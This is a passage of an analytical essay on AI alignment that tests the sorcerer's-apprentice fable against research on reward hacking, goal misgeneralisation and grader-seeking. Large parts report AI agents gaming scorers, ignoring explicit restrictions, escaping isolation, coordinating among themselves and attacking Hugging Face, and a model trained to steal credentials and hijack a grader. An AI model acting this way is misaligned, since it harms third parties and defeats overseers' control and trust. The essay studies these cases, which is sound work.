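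Russell agrees with Pinker and Brooks that it seems stupid for a machine to change the colour of the sky as a side effect while ignoring obvious signs of human displeasure. He suggests this is because people care about what others want and know that they don't fully understand it. He calls this a useful clue, and his own proposal, a machine that is uncertain about human preferences, includes both traits. Pinker and Brooks are therefore describing how a well-designed machine would behave, but they assume that intelligence alone would produce that behaviour.

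### A genie that knows and doesn't care

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written a version of the story in which understanding plays no part. He imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device with a tiny time machine inside that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take English, so he identifies her from a photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

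The device has an Emergency Regret Button and strongly disfavours any future in which someone presses it. The button fails as a safeguard because the device can satisfy this condition by stopping the owner from reaching it, and a burning beam falls on him. If he had ruled out explosions in advance, his mother might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. Each extra rule excludes one bad future and leaves the others, much like the rules for Russell's self-driving car.

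The pump understands nothing, so it cannot misunderstand its owner. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. He argues that a genie is safe only if it shares its owner's standards, in which case the owner hardly needs to make a wish. In a preface from May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were misrepresenting the essay as a prediction that superintelligent machines would fail to understand human values. He meant that what people must get a machine to *want* is complicated, however much the machine understands.

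Pinker could reply that a brilliant machine, unlike the pump, could work out this morality for itself. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already answered that argument in 2013. He imagined someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that this can't have happened, because the machine was neither stupid nor weak nor hostile, but he overlooks the possibility that it didn't care what he meant.

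Bensinger's more interesting point is that programmers would have to write the instruction to do what people really mean into an early version of the machine, which is too simple to know what "really mean" refers to. By the time the machine is clever enough to understand, it already has goals, and they come from programmers who couldn't define human values precisely. It could then correct itself only if those goals already gave it a reason to. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a later forum post defending Yudkowsky's view, applies this to a machine that puts everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy. The machine learns from people's protests that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but it continues to pursue it.

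These arguments show that a machine could understand people and still harm them, but not that a real one would. Bensinger's timing argument also depends on programmers writing the goals by hand before the machine learns what people mean, but language models learn what people mean before developers give them goals.

### Language models, which usually get the point

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and they usually grasp what people mean. If someone asks how to kill the lights, a model will explain how to turn them off. In October 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make people less worried. He asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now think it easier to give machines human values, given that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, seemed to follow directions and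 respect moral limits fairly well.

Barnett's claim was about writing human values down, and he stressed that he was not accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs wouldn't understand them. MIRI's writers had often said it would be hard to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, because human values are so complex. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett thought GPT-4 was already fairly good at judging outcomes, and expected models to do it about as reliably as people before long. Engineers could then consult such a model instead of defining human values themselves.

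Soares replied that he had never expected moral questions to be especially hard for language models. He recalled telling researchers at an AI company, around the start of 2022, that such questions would be no harder than any others. That is weak evidence of what he believed in 2016, because GPT-3 had already been out for more than a year when he spoke to them. His stronger reply was that even ordinary people can't pick out what is worth pursuing in a form that would be safe to give to a superintelligent optimiser. A judge who is right about nearly every plan that people propose may be wrong about a few strange ones, and an optimiser searching for the plan the judge scores highest will tend to find those.

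Another reply was that "pretty good" judgement would not be good enough. Barnett answered that human-level judgement was coming soon and offered to make the prediction precise. He seems right that one task has become easier. Anyone can now ask a language model whether blowing up the building is an acceptable way to rescue someone's mother and get an immediate answer, which was not possible in 2007.

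But a model may give the right answer and not act on it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considered whether GPT-4 merely predicted human morality without caring about it. He thought this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour carried over from training to new situations, as other abilities do. He also expected that people could supervise more capable systems, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. He was writing mainly about a chatbot, which did little besides produce answers. An agent also takes actions, which people can compare with its answers.

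### Models that know a shortcut is unwanted

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, made that comparison in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward or test in a way its designers did not want. METR gave models automatically scored programming and research tasks and looked for runs in which they cheated. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in below 1 per cent on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought this was mainly because o3 could see how the research tasks were scored.

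In one task, o3 had to make a piece of code run faster. It found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that its code seemed very fast. METR then asked it ten times whether its behaviour matched what the user intended, and its answer was no every time.

That makes a misreading unlikely, at least for this task. It doesn't prove that o3 considered the user's wishes while it was cheating, since a question about intentions may prompt a model to consider them for the first time. But even if o3 hadn't considered them until it was asked, it had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it, which is the gap between Pinker's third step and his fourth. The low rate on the software tasks also shows that o3 did not cheat whenever it had the chance. These results don't explain why training would produce a model that behaves like this.

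Later evidence points the same way. Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (July 2026) mentions a study in which AI systems under pressure used tools that they had been explicitly told not to use, an instruction that is hard to misread. Their *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (also July 2026) reports a warning from the Chinese company Moonshot that its latest model might show "excessive proactiveness" and make unexpected decisions for its users. It also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has begun to track cheating in tests of leading models. Neither the warning nor the tracking shows what the models knew, so METR's questions to o3 remain the more direct evidence.

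### Scoring the genie

Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of failure in their genie coefficient, named after the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, takes a request literally and produces a result the user never intended. Asked to deal with spam calls, it changes the user's phone number. A "golem" genie achieves the right end but causes damage along the way. Asked to buy a concert ticket, it poses as millions of buyers and crowds out everyone else. Ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, don't count as either.

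Schneier and Raghavan put the sorcerer's broom with the golem. This fits Soares's version of the Disney cartoon, in which the flood serves the task. It fits Goethe's poem less well, because there the flood doesn't help to fill the bath. Schneier and Raghavan aren't entirely consistent, since their companion essay puts the broom beside Midas as an example of a wish granted literally.

The standard for judging an agent is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, so people have to do the judging. Each test would contain a tempting misreading or a forbidden shortcut, and some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. The agents would work with real tools in a sealed copy of a real system, though that month's break-in at Hugging Face had begun in a supposedly isolated test. Schneier and Raghavan propose several rules for scoring:

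- Measure Dionysus and golem behaviour both separately and together, and judge an agent by its worst behaviour.
- Run the same model in several "harnesses", the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and limits its freedom, to find out which limits work.
- Weight each failure by the harm it would do, instead of just counting failures.
- Measure whether the agent gets the job done as well, because it could otherwise earn a perfect score by refusing, stalling or asking endless questions.

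These rules cover what an agent does but not what it knows. An agent that hacks an airline's website to book a sold-out flight gets the same golem score whether or not it realises that the customer would object. Asking it afterwards, as METR asked o3, would help to show whether it did. Engineers would want to know, because explaining the customer's wishes more clearly can help only if the agent hasn't understood them.

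The newsletter post *The Genie Problem* (EHO Musings, 2026) objects that people have been discussing intent and trying to measure it since ChatGPT appeared. Schneier and Raghavan partly concede this. They first claim that no major benchmark measures whether an AI does what its user means, but later mention tests for reward hacking in coding agents and for unpredictable behaviour in customer support. Their claim that nothing yet combines this work is easier to defend.

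The EHO Musings post mainly objects that agents have too much unsupervised authority. Schneier and Raghavan describe a programmer who asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar and came back to find it had opened browsers, written its own screenshot tool and started a web server. The post asks why anyone allowed this, and proposes testing whether an agent seeks approval before it significantly expands its authority. It admits that such steps are hard to separate from harmless ones. The test would suit the agent that hacks an airline, but the apprentice's broom would probably pass, because it floods the house with only the water pot and the errand the boy gave it.

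## Commands obeyed to the letter and goals learned in training

The broom's only goal is the one in the apprentice's order. A language model picks up goals in training, before any user types an instruction, as its developers adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until its behaviour scores well. Nobody writes those goals down. The tale leaves out training, which is a serious omission if a system's worst behaviour comes from its training and not from what its user asked for.

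### How a reward becomes a goal

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the network so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. The grader may be a person, a test program or another model. After many rounds, the network's learned goal is whatever it tends to pursue in practice. Engineers mostly have to infer this goal from the system's behaviour.

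Suppose a sorcerer trains brooms instead of enchanting them. He wants a full bath and a dry floor, but he scores each attempt only by the weight of the bath, so a broom doesn't lose points for flooding the floor. He could add the floor to the score and still fail. If the bath always stood under the east window during training, a broom might learn to pour water under the east window, and he wouldn't notice until he moved the bath. A more cunning broom might learn that the score depends on weight and put a stone in the bath. Even a broom that had learned the right goal might fail by tripping on the step.

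Soares saw this limit of the tale himself. In the Nautilus interview where he recommended the cartoon, he said his greater worry was how to aim a capable system at all, and he explained it by comparing training to natural selection. Selection favoured genomes that helped their carriers reproduce, and eventually produced human brains, whose hopes and fears often have nothing to do with reproduction. People use birth control even when they know why sex evolved. Soares expected that rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad would largely fail for similar reasons. One weakness of the comparison is that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, examine a half-trained system and change the reward. Soares allowed that they could design around the problem with a fair amount of extra work.

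Christian's phrase "totally compliant" looks doubtful beside the methods covered in his own book. *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) lists some of the book's stories. In one, a learning agent on a bicycle learns that riding in circles serves its goal better than reaching its destination, which is a kind of compliance if the reward counts as the order. In another, agents become so good at hiding from predators in trees that they forget how to leave, and starve. Systems that learn by imitation copy an example without being given an order.

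A system that learns by inference resembles the broom even less. It works out what people seem to want from their behaviour, and in a version called inverse reward design it treats even an explicit reward function as "mere evidence" of its designer's wishes. Christian gives the example of a driver who knocks the autopilot button with an elbow while reaching for a drink. The car would probably be right to ignore the button, because obeying it would hand control to someone who isn't holding the wheel.

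### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of a correct reward producing a wrong goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Throughout training, the coin lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it missed the coin and went to the end.

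Unlike the apprentice's order, the agent's reward was complete. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same points in every training level, so training did not favour either goal. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

More varied training did help. Di Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained only with the coin at the end, then kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward, and reportedly learned to pursue the coin. All of these researchers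 knew which two goals they had to separate, which is easy with one coin and one wall. But a language model trains on a huge variety of tasks, and its developers can't list every goal that fits them all.

### Whether a trained system wants its reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, has argued since 2022 that training doesn't teach AI systems to pursue a high score as their goal, or at least that nobody should assume it does. The assumption is natural because that goal fits almost any training task. Turner was answering people, including Yudkowsky, who in his view treated it as true by definition that systems seek reward.

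Turner argues that reward changes the network during training, but that the network need not represent reward or have it as a goal. His 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes an agent whose task is to eat pizza. A "reward optimizer", as he defines it, would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward, while an agent that had learned to want pizza would choose the pizza. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of training methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports a reply by the pseudonymous writer gwern that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner and gwern could both be right, because an algorithm that searches for high-reward actions differs from one that only strengthens whatever the system happened to do.

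Turner doesn't think the spread of reward hacking refutes him. He distinguishes gaming a specification, such as entering a software test's expected answers, from pursuing the reward signal itself, such as rewriting the reward function to always return the maximum. Claude altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials when Anthropic gradually nudged it towards the second kind of behaviour. Turner has, however, withdrawn an old argument that a system could hardly learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet have a concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. He also wrote that nobody knew how to test reliably why an AI took an action, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

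Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a test for part of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the preferences. They then gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often each wrote comprehensions. If, for example, the first copy did so 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the "grader gap" would be 70 points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero.

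The researchers tested several stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. In a check of the method, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had an average gap of 33 points, compared with 86 for a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The gap changed much less in a reward-hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5. In the study's simplest example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

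The answer 4 can hardly be called an unintended way of producing an odd number. But Turner's narrower prediction concerns systems that interfere with the reward signal and choose reward over the finished task more than 70 per cent of the time, without anyone training them to. These models only adjusted their answers to suit a grader, and the o3 versions were not finished products. Turner is right that systems do not, by definition, seek reward, but by 2026 there was good evidence that training can push a system towards seeking a grader's approval.

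### Consistent failure and random failure

The broom and the reward-seeker both fail in the same way every time. Trained systems also fail haphazardly, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of their error is of this sort. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split the error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. A broom that flooded the same floor in every trial would score 0, while one that flooded the floor in the first trial, watered the curtains in the second and stayed at the river in the third would score close to 1.

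The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming and multiple-choice questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even when comparing long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent can't do this with actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

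Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The broom would then be a poor guide to most failures. But the tale is about a flawed objective, and they add that the rewards in their tasks had no meaningful flaws, as far as they could tell. Where the reward is wrong, they worry that consistent errors will come to make up most failures, because more capable models will make fewer mistakes of every other kind. Their models also date from 2025 and worked on short tasks compared with those of agents that now run for days.

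### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one particular vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The instructions told agents to use only that vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. The vulnerability cannot be exploited in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

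METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a method for calculating the flag for any task, although early accounts had described them as stealing answers. They kept going because they believed a scorer would read the records of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how that scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flag. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, pointed out that ExploitGym's public code does penalise flags seen too early, which makes the mistake reasonable.

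METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 of the attackers that joined in the busiest hour. An attacker could have several.

| Motive for joining the attack | Attackers, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
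| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels closely. The labelling agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the attackers, and METR found that the model tended to side with the attackers.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) took the incident to show how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people assign them. On that reading, the agents resemble Goethe's broom, which follows an instruction too far. But the broom breaks no rule that it was plainly able to follow, whereas these agents discussed the restriction at length and worked hard to get round it. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra." MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes more generally that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat while mentioning it in their reasoning. An agent pursuing only the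 flag could have stopped on the first night.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the attack an extended form of reward hacking. That description fits better, since the agents were trying to get the flag to count. Fortune also reports that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the hardest 22 per cent, where honest work was least likely to pass.

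A drive to score well doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior either. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. Many of them thought their own scores were already lost, and one reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others simply wanted to help their "peers". One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which suggests that they had also learned a tendency to help each other.

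The attack also combined two things that Hägele and colleagues try to separate, a consistent wrong goal and incoherent action. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent joined in. At least one refused, calling the attack malicious. The agents that took part often acted incoherently. Agents announced waves of system resets that never came, crashed their own machines in experiments, and spent days trying to fool a check that nobody was running.

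METR's remit did not include how the agents came to behave like this in training. The most relevant evidence comes from *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew a model could cheat. They then tested it in simulations of recent incidents. In the Hugging Face simulation, it attacked its package manager, stole credentials, used Hugging Face to look for the answer key and tried to hijack the grader. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. The model checked that the site seemed real, then attacked it. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

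This makes reward hacking in training a plausible cause of the real break-in, but it doesn't show what OpenAI's training contained. Qi and colleagues claim only that the cause is plausible. The two readings of the incident can still be combined, though not in equal parts. The instruction gave the agents a target, and the impossible tasks gave them a reason to look for another way. Their readiness to break the instruction can't have come from the instruction itself and most likely came from training.

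### The training signal as an order

A defender of the tale can answer that a reward is a specification too. Whoever decides what the grader checks can forget the floor as easily as the apprentice did. Anthropic's account of reward tampering describes models that satisfy "the letter, but not necessarily the spirit" of their training. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, traces one such failure to reward functions that mix up what people want with what they believe will lead to it. A sorcerer who gave points for trips to the river, for example, might get a broom that walked back and forth all day with a leaking bucket.

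The defence works well for Anthropic's experiment, in which 80 environments rewarded a model for cheating and it learned to cheat. As in the apprentice's case, the remedy is a better order. After incidents involving its own models, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour.

CoinRun is harder to fit to the fable, because its reward was correct. One could fairly say that the training levels were part of the specification and that the researchers specified badly by always putting the coin in the same place. But that changes the lesson from "say everything you want" to "train on every situation in which what you want differs from something else", which doesn't apply to the apprentice, since he gave the broom an order and did not train it. Turner's point also matters here. The broom carries out the content of an order, whereas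 two systems trained with the same reward can end up with different goals.

The apprentice can also see the water rising, whereas a bad goal learned in training may go unnoticed. The model that Qi and colleagues trained appeared well behaved wherever there was no clear grader to satisfy, and they warn that ordinary tests would hardly have shown anything wrong with it. Højmark and colleagues add that punishing a reward-seeker's misbehaviour may only teach it what graders punish. Anthropic admits that its own audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

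The tale is right that a missing stop word is a problem, wherever the goal came from. On 4 July, before the attack, OpenAI's agents generated so much traffic that they knocked out the package store they were using to communicate. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the store with a clean copy, which erased the agents' messages, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, a new set of agents had built a new message board. They had their own stop words, HOLD, VETO and STOP, to avoid interfering with one another, although one agent that invited vetoes of a risky plan allowed only about forty seconds for them.

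Most of the agents stopped running at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. When one of them could no longer get in, it concluded that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to come back.
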